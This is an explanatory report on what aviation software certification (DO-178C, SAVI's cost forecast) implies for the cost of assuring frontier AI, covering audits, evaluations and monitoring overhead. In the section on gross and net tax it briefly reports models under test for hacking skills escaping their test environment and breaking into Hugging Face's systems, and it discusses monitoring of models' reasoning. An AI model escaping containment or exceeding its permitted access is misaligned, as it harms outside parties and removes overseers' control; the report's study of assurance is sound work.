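# What the cost of certifying safety-critical software implies for assuring frontier AI

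## How safety-critical software is certified and why it costs so much

Safety-critical software is software whose failure can injure or kill people. It flies airliners, sets railway signals and shuts down nuclear reactors. A company that makes it must usually convince an authority that it is acceptably safe before anyone may use it. Engineers use the word "assurance" for both the work of justifying confidence in the software's safety and the evidence that work produces. Certification is the authority's formal acceptance of that evidence. For the most critical programs, assurance can cost several times as much as the programming.

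Frontier models are general-purpose AI models that are among the most capable of their time, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. They have up to trillions of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and no fixed task, and their makers release a new version every few months. No authority certifies them the way aviation authorities certify aircraft. Whether one could, and how much it would cost, depends a good deal on what aviation certification involves.

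### DO-178C and its levels

The main standard for airborne software is DO-178C, which the American standards body RTCA and its European counterpart EUROCAE issued in 2012. It sets objectives and lets developers choose how to meet them. For instance, developers must show that a component's detailed requirements comply with the broader requirements above them. The number of objectives depends on the software's design assurance level (DAL), which is graded from A to E according to the worst effect a failure of the software could have. *A Practical Implementation of Customized Scrum-Based Agile Framework in Aerospace Software Development* (Umer, 2025) gives the objectives and the depth of testing at each level, and the failure rates in the table come from *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* (Rushby, 2011).

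| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Tolerable rate per flight hour | Objectives | Code that tests must exercise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic: usually loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion | 71 | Every condition within every decision |
| B | Hazardous: the crew may be unable to cope | 1 in 10 million | 69 | Every decision |
| C | Major: a significant loss of safety margin | 1 in 100,000 | 62 | Every statement |
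| D | Minor: inconvenience or extra work | – | 26 | No set amount |
| E | None | – | 0 | No set amount |

The count barely moves between Level C and Level A. What grows there is independence, meaning that somebody other than the author of a piece of work must check it. Rapita Systems' *DO-178C Guidance* lists 5 objectives with independence at Level D, 8 at C, 21 at B and 33 at A. (Other published tallies run three lower at every level, so the trend is safer to quote than the numbers.)

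*Explicate '78* (Holloway and Graydon, 2018), a NASA study for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), reconstructed the argument implicit in the standard. At Level D, developers show that the software's requirements faithfully refine what the aircraft's designers asked for, and that the finished program meets them. Level C adds the layers in between, such as detailed requirements and source code. Level B adds a few more objectives and a good deal of independent checking. Holloway and Graydon found that Level A adds only stronger grounds for believing the software has the properties already claimed at Level B, without establishing any new ones.

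Other industries grade software similarly. IEC 61508, for industrial control systems, has safety integrity levels (SIL) 1 to 4, and ISO 26262, for road vehicles, has automotive safety integrity levels (ASIL) A to D.

### One failure in a billion hours

Aviation rules require any catastrophic failure to be "extremely improbable", which regulators explain as not expected to happen during the entire operational life of all aircraft of one type. To help judge this, they use a figure of one in a billion per flight hour, which applies to each catastrophic failure condition, not to the aircraft as a whole.

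Rushby derives the one-in-a-billion figure in two ways. The first assumes that 100 aircraft of one type each fly 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, about 10 million hours in all, and that each has 10 systems with 10 potentially catastrophic failures apiece. For none of those 100 failures to happen in that time, each must have a rate below about one per billion hours. The second uses the accident record of older aircraft, which had roughly one serious accident per million hours. System failures caused about a tenth of these, or one per 10 million hours. Dividing that rate among the same 100 possible failures again gives one per billion hours for each. The assumptions are out of date, since production runs are now in the thousands and aircraft fly far more hours, but the figure is still used.

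No feasible amount of testing could demonstrate such a rate directly, and DO-178C does not call for a demonstration. Its objectives concern correctness, and developers simply do more of them at higher levels. Rushby calls this a conundrum: why should more evidence of correctness mean a lower rate of failure? His answer, in simplified form, is an inequality:

P(software fails) ≤ P(software is imperfect) × P(it fails, given that it is imperfect)

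"Perfect" here means that the software will never suffer a safety failure, however long it runs. Nuclear regulators assume that software is imperfect, which sets the first factor to 1, and rely on heavy testing to push the second, the probability that imperfect software fails, below about one in a thousand. Aviation regulators instead assume that imperfect software will fail, so they rely entirely on making flaws unlikely, which is the purpose of the reviews and traces.

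Rushby doubts that Level A work makes flaws as unlikely as the target of one failure in a billion hours implies. He infers a real failure rate closer to one in 10 million per hour, perhaps worse, from several incidents in which software played a part and the hours flown. If system testing accounts for a factor of a thousand, Level A work may reduce the chance that a flaw remains only to about one in ten thousand. These figures are rough, as he acknowledges, but they suggest that one in a billion is better read as a design goal than as a measured result.

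### Where the effort goes

AdaCore's *Compliance with DO-178C/ED-12C Guidance* describes how engineers refine a system's requirements into high-level requirements for the software as a whole, then into low-level requirements for its components, then into source code, and finally into the executable program. Reviewers check each layer against the one above. Engineers also trace every requirement to its code and tests, and every line of code back to a requirement. Testers write tests from the requirements, using both normal and abnormal inputs, and someone must then check the verification work itself.

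Structural coverage, the best-known part of that last task, measures how much of the code the tests have exercised. For example, a program might sound an alarm if the aircraft is low and its landing gear is up, or if a radar reports terrain ahead. Level C requires the tests to run every statement, so one test that sets off the alarm is enough. Level B needs a second test in which the alarm stays off. Level A requires modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which means showing that each of the three conditions can change the outcome on its own. That takes at least four tests, and a large program contains thousands of such decisions.

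The extra tests also make the requirements more expensive to write. Rushby points out that testers must derive the tests from the requirements and still reach every branch of the code, so the requirements have to be nearly as detailed as the code itself. The same rule exposes code that no requirement explains.

Published figures for the cost of certification are few and poor. Aviation Week reported that code which takes one person-year to write might need 6 to 10 person-years to certify at Level A, depending on how well the engineers know the process. The report is undated but comes from the period of DO-178B, the previous version of the standard, and its range is best treated as a rule of thumb. *Formal Verification of Critical Aerospace Software* (2012) puts verification and validation at more than half of development costs. That sounds much lower, but the two figures may well describe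 the same projects. If a project took one person-year of coding, two of requirements and design, and five of verification, the work other than coding would be seven times the coding, while verification would be 63 per cent of the total. A multiplier is therefore of little use unless one knows what its author counted as certification.

The cost also varies with the people doing the work. Umer compared two similar aerospace projects, one run in short iterative cycles and the other in the traditional sequence, and found that the iterative project took 76 per cent less effort per requirement while still meeting Level A objectives. That is about a fourfold difference within one industry and one standard, though it comes from a single pair of projects. It is safe to conclude that certification at Level A costs several times as much as the coding, and that nobody has measured the multiple well enough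 to apply it as a constant to another technology.

### The eight steps around the code

DO-178C covers only part of the work of making an aircraft safe. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, by two veterans of critical-systems engineering (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024), sets out the whole process in eight simplified steps, using an autopilot as the example.

1. Engineers describe the environment: the aircraft, the weather, the sensors and how they fail, and the people and other systems involved.
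2. They write system requirements, which state what effect the autopilot should have, such as holding altitude within a given range. How it does so comes later.
3. They carry out a hazard analysis. A hazard is a condition of the system in its surroundings that can lead to harm, such as the nose pitching down without a command.
4. They write safety requirements, which constrain the system and set tolerable failure rates. One standing rule is that no single fault may cause a catastrophe.
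5. They validate the requirements, checking that these remove or mitigate every hazard. A remedy can bring hazards of its own (a fire-suppression system may fail or go off by mistake), so the first five steps repeat until nothing new turns up.
6. They specify how the system will work, and send any newly noticed hazard back up the chain.
7. They build the system and verify that the specification and the finished product satisfy the safety requirements.
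8. They assemble a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. An authority can then decide whether to allow it into service.

Most of the costly labour under DO-178C falls in step 7, with some in step 6. Holloway and Graydon stress that the standard assumes a separate safety process has already found the hazards and that the system requirements are sound.

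Bloomfield and Rushby report that no accident of a modern aircraft has resulted from a failure of verification. They attribute all of the accidents to problems in requirements validation (step 5), and often in the four steps that feed it. Their example is the fatal crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX. A fault in one angle-of-attack sensor could lead an automatic system called MCAS to push the nose down, and the engineers had not dealt with the likelihood and hazards of that single fault. Checking the code more thoroughly against the same requirements would not have helped. Rushby had reached much the same view in 2011, when he reported that essentially all the flight-software failures he knew of came from bad requirements and none from programming errors.

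This evidence is limited because the companies do not publish their internal data, so outsiders learn of a flaw only when it causes an incident that somebody investigates. A clean record for step 7 also does not mean that the money spent there is wasted, since the companies were spending that money when they achieved the record. Rushby also credits factors that no standard provides, including scrupulous accident investigation, a handful of experienced companies, and aircraft generations 10 to 20 years apart. He concludes that the approach works rather well, but that nobody knows exactly how well or why.

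### How companies assure frontier models

At the end of 2026, a company preparing to release a frontier model runs capability evaluations, which are sets of tasks that test whether the model could, for example, help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. It has people attack the model to provoke harmful behaviour, a practice called red-teaming. It applies its own safety framework, a policy that ties dangerous capabilities to safeguards, and publishes many of the results in a document called a system card.

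*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI are expanding their work with outside evaluators, amid doubts about the state of the science and the field's independence. In November, OpenAI announced that staff from four outside organisations would become "embedded assessors". Many safety researchers thought this fell far short of the employee-level access that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Some evaluators have also come under attack for close ties to the effective altruism movement (Curi, 2026, *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*). California and dozens of countries want to make audits by such evaluators mandatory, according to CalMatters' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*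 (2026).

In aviation, the FAA leaves much of its oversight to Designated Engineering Representatives, whom it approves but manufacturers employ. Rushby concedes that this can look like a fox guarding a henhouse, but argues that insiders know the system better and are more numerous. The representatives also have an agreed list of objectives to check, while AI evaluators have no list of comparable detail. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) makes a related point in its title.

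Current practice in frontier AI covers the eight steps only in part. Safety frameworks cover some of steps 3 and 4 by naming certain hazards and attaching safeguards to them. Bloomfield and Rushby object that the commitments AI companies made at the 2024 Seoul summit focus on worst cases without explaining how they were chosen, and overlook small harms repeated on a vast scale. Several companies publish documents on how their models should behave, which is a loose version of step 2. Evaluations and red-teaming belong to step 7, but the testers have no specification to test against and little understanding of how the model works inside. Bloomfield and Rushby say that such methods deliver "very low confidence". A system card contains the kind of evidence step 8 needs, and a safety case would add an argument connecting that evidence to a claim about a particular use.

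Steps 1, 5 and 6 are close to empty, and Bloomfield and Rushby give two reasons why the steps are hard to complete. A general-purpose model can end up in almost any setting, so its maker cannot describe the environment or validate requirements for it, which obstructs steps 1 to 5. Machine learning obstructs steps 6 and 7, because training produces a working model without a design that an engineer can read. Bloomfield and Rushby would leave the first five steps to whoever builds a particular application on the model. Aviation offers a precedent, because the FAA certifies aircraft, engines and propellers but never software on its own.

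Their survey of company frameworks dates from late 2024, and outside evaluation has grown since. This usefully makes step 7 more independent, but it does not supply the missing steps. More ambitious technical proposals also leave gaps. "Guaranteed safe" AI, a research programme that would pair a model with a formal safety specification, a mathematical model of the world and an automatic verifier, covers steps 1, 4 and 7 by Bloomfield and Rushby's count. It omits hazard analysis, requirements validation and the safety case, the three steps they consider most important and most prone to failure.

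## What an assurance tax is and how large it is for AI today

An assurance tax is the extra money and time a company spends, and the capability it gives up, to justify confidence in the safety of a system it builds and releases. The baseline is what the same company would have spent, and when it would have released the system, if it had not needed to justify that confidence. Testing the company would do anyway, because a model that answers badly does not sell, is not part of the tax.

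The assurance tax has four parts. The first is one-time spending, such as building tests that later versions can share. The second is spending on every release, for computing time, staff to read the results and outside auditors. The third is delay, since a finished model earns nothing while the company gathers evidence. The fourth is lost capability or markets, when the company switches off a feature or stays out of a country because it cannot show that the product is safe there. Only the first two appear as expenses in a company's accounts, so most published figures leave out the others.

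A company can also reduce one part of the tax by increasing another. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a lab that divides its computing power among capability research, safety research and customers. If the lab takes extra computing power for safety from its customers, new capabilities arrive on the same dates but customers get less service. If it takes the computing power from capability research, the capabilities arrive later. Which option sacrifices less depends on how much customers stand to gain once the lab has finished the technology. Gan's numbers come from assumptions and not from any lab's records, but the trade-off is real, so a tax that looks small in dollars may still cause a long delay.

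### Alignment and paperwork

The assurance tax differs from the better-known "alignment tax", which is the extra cost of making a model aligned, roughly meaning that it does what people intend. Assurance is the work of showing that the model is safe. A company could align a model well but be unable to prove it, or could prove that a model is dangerous.

Leike (2022), in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, splits the alignment tax into lost performance, development cost and time to deployment. He guessed that InstructGPT, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 trained to follow instructions, cost 5 to 20 per cent as much to develop as GPT-3. He also noted that the performance tax can be negative. Human raters preferred an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to a GPT-3 more than a hundred times larger, because the larger model had not been trained to help them. Assurance does not bring this benefit,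 because an audit report does not improve a model's answers.

The assurance tax and the alignment tax overlap in practice. If red-teamers discover that a model will explain how to make a nerve agent, finding the flaw is assurance and training the model not to do it is alignment, but one team may do both from one budget.

Compliance costs also differ from the assurance tax. They can include money spent on forms nobody reads, which produce no confidence, and they leave out thorough model testing that no law requires, which is part of the tax. Estimates of what a law will cost therefore measure assurance only loosely, as the dispute over the EU's AI Act illustrates.

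In its 2021 impact assessment for the AI Act, the European Commission estimated what the rules would add to the cost of an average "high-risk" system, such as software that screens job applicants, that cost about €170,000 to develop. Compliance would cost the supplier €6,000 to €7,000 and verification another €3,000 to €7,500, together roughly 5 to 9 per cent of the development cost. The same year, the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, forecast that the Act would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years and cut investment in AI by almost 20 per cent. Researchers at the Centre for European Policy Studies, who had worked on the study behind the Commission's figures, replied that the think tank had misused them. The study did estimate an overhead of 17 per cent, but only for a firm that did not already meet any of the requirements, and only for high-risk systems, which the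 researchers expected to be 5 to 15 per cent of all AI.

Much of the disagreement was therefore about the baseline and which systems to count. These estimates are of little use for frontier models, which cost far more than €170,000 and for which legislators later added separate duties.

### One cost, many percentages

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) loosely estimates that an outside audit lasting several months, the second of four levels it proposes, might cost $1 million or more. Anthropic had revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026 (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*), so a $1 million audit in that quarter would have cost it about 0.006 per cent of revenue. The percentage is very different when the cost is divided by something other than revenue. The table's compute figure comes from *Anthropic’s compute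 spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You), and its last two rows are illustrative assumptions.

| $1 million as a share of | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's revenue for the quarter | $17 billion | 0.006% |
| Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure for the quarter | nearly $10 billion | 0.01% |
| One training run (assumed) | $500 million | 0.2% |
| Twenty evaluators for a quarter, at $400,000 each per year (assumed) | $2 million | 50% |

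Certification at Level A, by contrast, costs several times as much as coding. If it costs six times as much, the tax is 600 per cent, which is 100,000 times the 0.006 per cent above. That ratio depends on what certification is measured against, so it doesn't show that aviation takes safety 100,000 times as seriously. Suppose a manufacturer spends $10 million writing the critical software for a new airliner and $60 million certifying it, and eventually sells $50 billion worth of the aircraft. Certification is then 600 per cent of the coding cost but 0.12 per cent of revenue, which is about 20 times the figure for the AI audit.

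In Leike's example, alignment work would otherwise cost 1 per cent as much as developing a new model, so a tax of 1,000 per cent on that work raises its cost to only 11 per cent of the development cost.

The numerators also differ. An audit fee pays outsiders to examine work that the company has already done. The aviation multiple covers a broader set of costs, including the company's own labour in writing requirements, tests and traces.

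AI audits and DO-178C certification also buy different things. Under DO-178C, someone has to account for every line of code. Brundage and colleagues explain that a $1 million AI audit could catch negligence, cherry-picked test results, or a gap between a company's policy and its practice in the areas examined. It could not reliably detect problems in systems the auditors did not sample, training runs the company hid from them, or sophisticated fraud. Cheaper audits, which take a few weeks, rely largely on what the company tells the auditors.

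A small tax may therefore mean only that the assurance is shallow, and some evidence suggests that it is. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve AI companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from aviation, nuclear power and other high-risk industries. The scores ranged from 8 to 34 per cent, with a median of 18, and seven companies scored zero on internal audit. The scores cover written commitments, and a company may do more or less than it promises. Still, it is hard to believe that an industry with such weak commitments has achieved aviation's level of confidence at a tiny fraction of the cost.

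### What companies spend now

Standard tests are cheap to run. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor and colleagues (2025) tested nine models on nine sets of tasks for AI agents. The 21,730 attempts cost about $40,000, or less than $2 each. These tests measured ability, but a determined search for dangerous behaviour takes more compute and much more skill. At the salary assumed above, $1 million pays for two and a half person-years, so people probably account for most of an audit's cost. Brundage and colleagues expect automation to lower that cost, but they say higher stakes may justify using more compute for auditing, which could cancel the saving.

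Monitoring a model continuously costs more. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) describes new safeguards, including wider monitoring of its models' written reasoning. This monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the compute cost of the work it covers, and OpenAI does not plan to bill customers for it, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*.

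The 20 per cent applies only to the work the monitoring system covers, which is trial-and-error training and evaluations in which OpenAI's stronger models use tools. *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (Liu, 2026), a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, specifies that the figure is a share of the compute used to run the monitored models and varies a good deal between tasks. If the covered work used a quarter of a company's compute, the overhead would be 5 per cent of the company's total. Some of this overhead is also for a safeguard, since the monitor is meant to raise an alarm within 30 minutes as well as supply evidence.

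Anthropic has published a broader estimate that safety work used about 6 per cent of its research and development compute from 13 to 20 July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). In the analysis behind the estimate, *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic cautioned that it would expect such numbers to shift if companies agreed to slow down together.

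If the week was typical of the quarter, and between 30 and 70 per cent of the nearly $10 billion Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure went to research and development, safety work used $180 million to $420 million of that spending, or about 1 to 2.5 per cent of revenue. That is hundreds of times the price of the audit. This rough estimate leaves out salaries, which would raise it, but includes research on making models safe, which belongs to the alignment tax. Assurance could account for most of the total or very little of it.

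Publication counts are a poorer guide. *How Much of AI Labs’ Research Is Safety?* found a marked decline in the safety share of Anthropic's published research, but noted that the company's product teams may just have started publishing more.

### From certified software to safe AI

People who expect safe AI to be very expensive often reason from certified software. Set out in full, the argument needs five premises.

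1. Assuring the most critical aircraft software costs several times as much as writing it.
2. The cost comes from the level of confidence that authorities demand, and not from the particular method by which aviation obtains it.
3. Safe AI requires a similar level of confidence.
4. Relative to the cost of building the system, that confidence is at least as expensive for a frontier model as for an autopilot.
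5. A cost several times that of building the system is a heavy burden on the company that pays it.

The conclusion is that safe AI will carry a heavy tax too.

Level A work is clearly expensive, but the demand for confidence may not explain the cost. Much of the labour goes into matching requirements to lines of code and testing every condition, and a trained model has no such lines to match. Another method might reach the same confidence at a higher or lower cost.

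How much confidence we need in an AI model depends on what people use it for. Suggesting recipes requires far less than operating a chemical plant, but the same model may do both.

The argument depends mostly on the claim about relative cost, and the evidence for that claim is weak. In its favour, nobody can read a model's design, and each new generation may behave in ways its makers did not expect. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (2026), OpenAI called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement-learning run continues, while admitting that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power would be hard. Against it, a frontier model is so expensive to build that an enormous assurance effort could still be a modest fraction of the cost. With the assumed training run of $500 million, a company could spend five hundred times the price of the audit and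 pay a tax of only 100 per cent. The aviation multiple cannot settle the question, because it does not show how assurance effort scales for a trained model.

A company might be able to afford assurance that costs several times as much as building its models. If it trained four models a year at $500 million each and paid aviation's multiple of 6 to 10 on each, its assurance bill would be $12 billion to $20 billion a year. That is 18 to 29 per cent of $68 billion, which is Anthropic's third-quarter revenue multiplied by four. Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in that quarter, so the bill would be a severe burden, though not an obviously impossible one. The calculation assumes that the evidence can be bought, and obtaining it may be harder than paying for it.

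The argument gives good reason to think that evidence as good as aviation's would cost AI companies far more than they pay now, but it doesn't show how much more.

### Gross and net tax

All these figures are gross. The net tax is what remains after subtracting the money a company saves by finding flaws early and so avoiding rework, accidents and lawsuits. In 2021 Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge over the 737 MAX, in addition to what it lost from the grounding of the aircraft. A better hazard analysis would have cost far less. More testing of the code would have added to the gross tax and saved nothing, so the saving depends on which assurance work a company pays for.

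AI companies have begun to pay such costs. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code. After the accident, OpenAI extended its monitoring and had to pay for it anyway. Extending it earlier might have prevented the accident.

The break-even point is easy to calculate for a cheap measure. If a serious incident would cost a company $1 billion, a $1 million audit pays for itself if it lowers the chance of one by 0.1 percentage points. Heavier spending is harder to justify. A programme costing $1.2 billion a year, about the middle of the range estimated above for Anthropic's safety compute, would have to lower the yearly chance of a $10 billion incident by 12 percentage points. Companies do not know the chance of such an incident well enough to say whether the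 programme would lower it that much.

Companies that pay for assurance also do not collect all of the savings from preventing accidents. An accident that harms outsiders costs the company only what it loses through courts, insurers and departing customers, and in a large enough catastrophe that could be a small part of the damage. Assurance can therefore save the public more than it costs and still be a net loss to the company that buys it.

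## The forecast that growing avionics code would become unaffordable

Around 2010, the System Architecture Virtual Integration (SAVI) programme, whose members included Boeing, Airbus and the FAA, warned that the software on new airliners would soon cost more than anyone could pay. SAVI was part of the Aerospace Vehicle Systems Institute (AVSI), a research cooperative based at Texas A&M University. It reasoned that code was growing exponentially and that development effort was growing even faster. People who expect assurance to become unaffordable as AI models grow reason in much the same way, and enough time has passed to check SAVI's forecast.

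### The line and the limit

The fullest version is a chart that SAVI's manager presented to a defence conference (Ward, 2012, *AVSI's System Architecture Virtual Integration Program*). It plots the software on each airliner in source lines of code (SLOC), the usual measure of software size. An early Airbus A300 had 4,000 to 6,000 lines, the A320 had 800,000, and the Boeing 777, which entered service in 1995, had 4 million. The fitted line is

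ln(lines of code) = 0.17718 × year − 338.5

A slope of 0.177 means that code doubles every 3.9 years (ln 2 divided by 0.177). The equation gives 3.2 million lines for 1995, close to the 777's total. Ward's projections reach 61 million lines, then 134 million, and finally 299 million in about 2020.

SAVI estimated the cost of these sizes with COCOMO II, a widely used model that predicts the effort of a software project mainly from its size:

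effort = A × size^E × M

Here size is in thousands of lines of code, A is a constant, and M is a product of multipliers for factors such as the skill of the staff. If the exponent E is above 1, each line costs more in a large project than in a small one, because more people have to coordinate and more parts have to fit together. The model estimated that software of the sizes projected for 2010 to 2020 would cost more than $10 billion. Ward therefore marked 27 million lines of code as the "assumed affordability limit" and ended the fitted trend line there. SAVI claimed that the industry could not continue as it had, and did not expect anyone to build an airliner with 299 million lines of code.

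The chart lists five costs separately from the sizes, so the pairs below assume that larger sizes have higher costs.

| Software | Lines | Estimated cost | Cost per line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airbus A310 | 400,000 | $38 million | $95 |
| Airbus A320 | 800,000 | $81 million | $101 |
| Airbus A330/340 | 2 million | $290 million | $145 |
| Assumed limit | 27 million | $7.8 billion | $289 |
| Projection for 2020 | 299 million | $160 billion | $535 |

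This matching is an inference, but the steady rise in cost per line supports it. If the $290 million were the cost for the 777, for instance, the cost per line would drop to $73, which makes little sense in a model where larger projects cost more per line.

SAVI's publications give different costs for 27 million lines of code. *System Architecture Virtual Integration* (Feiler, Hansson and colleagues, 2009) puts the cost above $10 billion. A conference paper with the same main title (Feiler, Wrage and Hansson, 2010) repeats that figure in its introduction but later uses $9.2 billion, assuming that developers reuse 70 per cent of the code. The limit is best read as a round number close to the point where the programme's members became uncomfortable.

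### How fast effort grows with size

AVSI's *About the SAVI Program* compares two fighter aircraft. The F-35 has about 175 times as much code as the F-16, and AVSI estimates that it took 300 times the development effort. If effort grows as a power of size, the exponent is

ln 300 / ln 175 = 5.70 / 5.16 = 1.10

Doubling the code then multiplies the effort by about 2.15, and a line of F-35 code took 1.7 times as much work as a line of F-16 code.

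Effort grows as a power of code size, not exponentially as AVSI describes it, and the difference is enormous for large programs. If growth were exponential, and the move from the F-16 to the F-35 multiplied effort by 300, then doubling the F-35's code would multiply it by roughly 300 again. Effort does grow exponentially over time, because the code itself was doubling every 3.9 years. With an exponent of 1.10, effort would double about every 3.5 years, which is faster than the code but hardly the "alarmingly higher rate" AVSI describes elsewhere.

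The comparison is also weaker evidence than it looks, because AVSI's 300 may be an output of COCOMO II rather than independent evidence for it. The model's exponent ranges from 0.91 to about 1.23, depending on five ratings of the project, and is 1.10 when all five are average. With that exponent, a 175-fold increase in size gives a 293-fold increase in effort, which is close to AVSI's figure.

It is also unclear what AVSI counted. Aviation Today's *Embedded Overall* (2008) cites US Government Accountability Office figures of at least 5 million lines of code for the F-35's flight program and about 22.9 million for the whole aircraft. If the 175 came from the larger count and the 300 covered only the flight program, an exponent calculated from matching counts would be nearly 1.6. The costs in the table imply a different exponent, about 1.26 from the smallest size to the largest.

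Such differences matter greatly when extrapolating to large projects. For a project of 27 million lines, moving from the bottom of COCOMO II's range of exponents to the top multiplies the estimate by about 25. Some of that range reflects how well people do the work. In *The ROI of systems engineering*, Boehm, Valerdi and Honour (2008) used the 161 projects in the COCOMO II database to compare those that did a minimal job of defining the architecture and resolving risks with those that did a very thorough one. After they allowed for other cost drivers, the difference in cost was 18 per cent for small projects and 92 per cent for very large ones. This is consistent with a difference of about 0.07 in the exponent, which would roughly double the cost at 27 million lines.

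COCOMO II estimates the cost of development as a whole, including design, coding and testing, so none of these figures is a cost of certification. The model has a rating for required reliability, but the highest setting, for software whose failure could kill someone, raises effort by only 26 per cent over the average setting. SAVI's forecast was therefore about whether aircraft software in general would be affordable. It applies to assurance only if assurance keeps a roughly constant share of the total cost, which SAVI did not try to show.

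### What happened

The Boeing 787 is the best test of the forecast. The fitted line reaches 54 million lines of code in 2011, the year the aircraft entered service. Aviation Today reported in 2008 that the 787 had more than 8 million, and New Electronics' *Aerospace time to modernise* also gives about 8 million, so the prediction was nearly seven times too high. The 787's code was still growing in 2008, but even 12 million lines would have been less than a quarter of the prediction.

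The 787 should be dated by its entry into service, because the 777 fits the line only when dated that way and the same rule should apply to both. Boeing's engineers worked out the 787's avionics in the early to mid-2000s, according to Aviation Today's *Airbus A350 Boeing 787 a generational leap in avionics* (2015). The line passes through about 16 million in 2004, so dating the aircraft to its design would shrink the error to a factor of two.

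How much growth slowed depends on which of the 777's software is counted. A Boeing software manager reported 2.5 million lines of newly developed code, and more than 4 million with off-the-shelf and optional software included (Pehrson, *Software Development for the Boeing 777*). The 787 has about twice the larger figure. Aviation Today says the 787 has four times as much code as the 777, which would put the 777 at 2 million lines. Code therefore doubled once or twice in the 16 years between the two aircraft, or every 8 to 16 years. At SAVI's rate, it would have grown 17-fold.

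Other airliners add little evidence on whether code growth slowed. The European regulator, EASA, certified the Airbus A350-900 in September 2014, the year by which Feiler and colleagues had expected 27 million lines of code in their 2009 report. Airbus' *The advent of the software-defined aircraft* (2026) says that modular avionics systems like the A350's typically manage 20 to 30 functions, but it gives no line count. The evidence that growth slowed therefore comes mainly from comparing two Boeing aircraft.

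The affordability limit remains untested. Interpolating from the table above gives a cost of about $1.7 billion for the 787's 8 million lines, far below the $10 billion limit. We also can't tell from these line counts whether the cost per line fell, because that would require knowing what the manufacturers actually spent on software.

Military projects came closer. On the wider count, the F-35 is not far short of 27 million lines of code. The aircraft does fly, though Aerospace Testing International attributes its long delays to the complexity of its software. The US Army's Future Combat System, a planned network of vehicles and sensors, had 95.1 million lines by the same government count. The Pentagon cancelled it in 2009 for reasons that went well beyond software.

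Software can also delay aircraft with far less code than that. Before the first flight of its CSeries airliner, Bombardier announced that validating the systems and integrating the software was taking longer than expected. A forecast expressed only in dollars leaves out such delays.

### Why growth slowed

Cost is unlikely to fully explain why code stopped doubling every four years, though if it does, SAVI's warning was right. The trend had already broken by November 2008, when the 787's code size was in print, a year before Feiler and colleagues published their report. The 787's software would also have cost about $1.7 billion by SAVI's own pricing, well below the limit. Much of the earlier growth may instead have come from replacing analogue systems with digital ones, which a manufacturer can do only once. The evidence does not distinguish between these explanations, and growth may resume,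 since Airbus expects code to play a more prominent role in its next generation of aircraft.

The industry also changed how it produces and checks code. Manufacturers reuse components across aircraft, so they don't pay to develop everything again. Tools generate source code from engineers' models, so people write less by hand. SAVI's own remedy was virtual integration, in which suppliers submit models of their subsystems and the manufacturer checks that the subsystems fit together before anyone builds them. Feiler and colleagues estimated in 2010 that this would save $2.4 billion of the $9.2 billion cost of a 27-million-line system, or 26 per cent, though they were arguing for a programme that would cost $86 million.

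Partitioning, which keeps programs on a shared computer apart, probably mattered as much. Without it, a fault in trivial software could corrupt critical software on the same computer. An engineer quoted by Aviation Today gives the example of a yaw damper, which stops an aircraft's tail from swinging, sharing a processor with a coffee maker. Developers traditionally tested everything to Level A. Operating systems that partition programs let them check each one at its own level. An executive at Green Hills Software, which sells such systems, spoke of "$1,000-a-line" rigour for Level A. If all 27 million lines needed that, they would cost $27 billion. If only a tenth did, and the rest cost an assumed $100 a line, the total would be about $5 billion. Even within aviation, then, the amount of code alone is a poor guide to cost.

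### Extrapolating to AI

A forecast that AI assurance will become unaffordable as models grow needs the same premises as SAVI's, and the aviation record treats them differently.

SAVI assumed that avionics code would keep growing at its historical rate, but in airliners it did not. AI developers may have stronger reasons to keep building larger systems, but extrapolating from past models is just as vulnerable to a change in the trend. An error would show sooner, though, because new models appear far more often than new airliners.

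Nobody has tested the premise that effort rises slightly faster than size. It was plausible for avionics, where certification proceeds line by line. It would carry over to AI only if assurers had to work through some comparable quantity piece by piece, and parameters are only a candidate. The exponent would also have to come from data on AI. If the relevant quantity grew a thousandfold, effort would grow about 2,000-fold with SAVI's exponent of 1.10, 6,000-fold with the 1.26 implied by its table, and 32-fold if effort grew only with the square root of size.

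SAVI's total also assumed that the methods of the time would continue and that an average cost per line was meaningful. Partitioning undermined both assumptions, but AI companies may find it harder to use. An engineer can put the yaw damper and the coffee maker in separate partitions, whereas a frontier model uses the same parameters for harmless and dangerous tasks. If assurers cannot isolate the dangerous abilities, they may have to examine the whole model at the highest level of rigour, and this part of SAVI's argument would then apply better to AI than it did to aircraft.

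The forecast also assumed a fixed budget. Ten billion dollars is a lot to spend on one airliner's software, but Anthropic now takes in more than that in a single quarter. Because the AI industry's revenue changes so quickly, it makes more sense to compare the growth of assurance costs with the growth of revenue than to set a fixed limit. If revenue grew tenfold while assurance costs grew fivefold, assurance would become more affordable even though it cost more.

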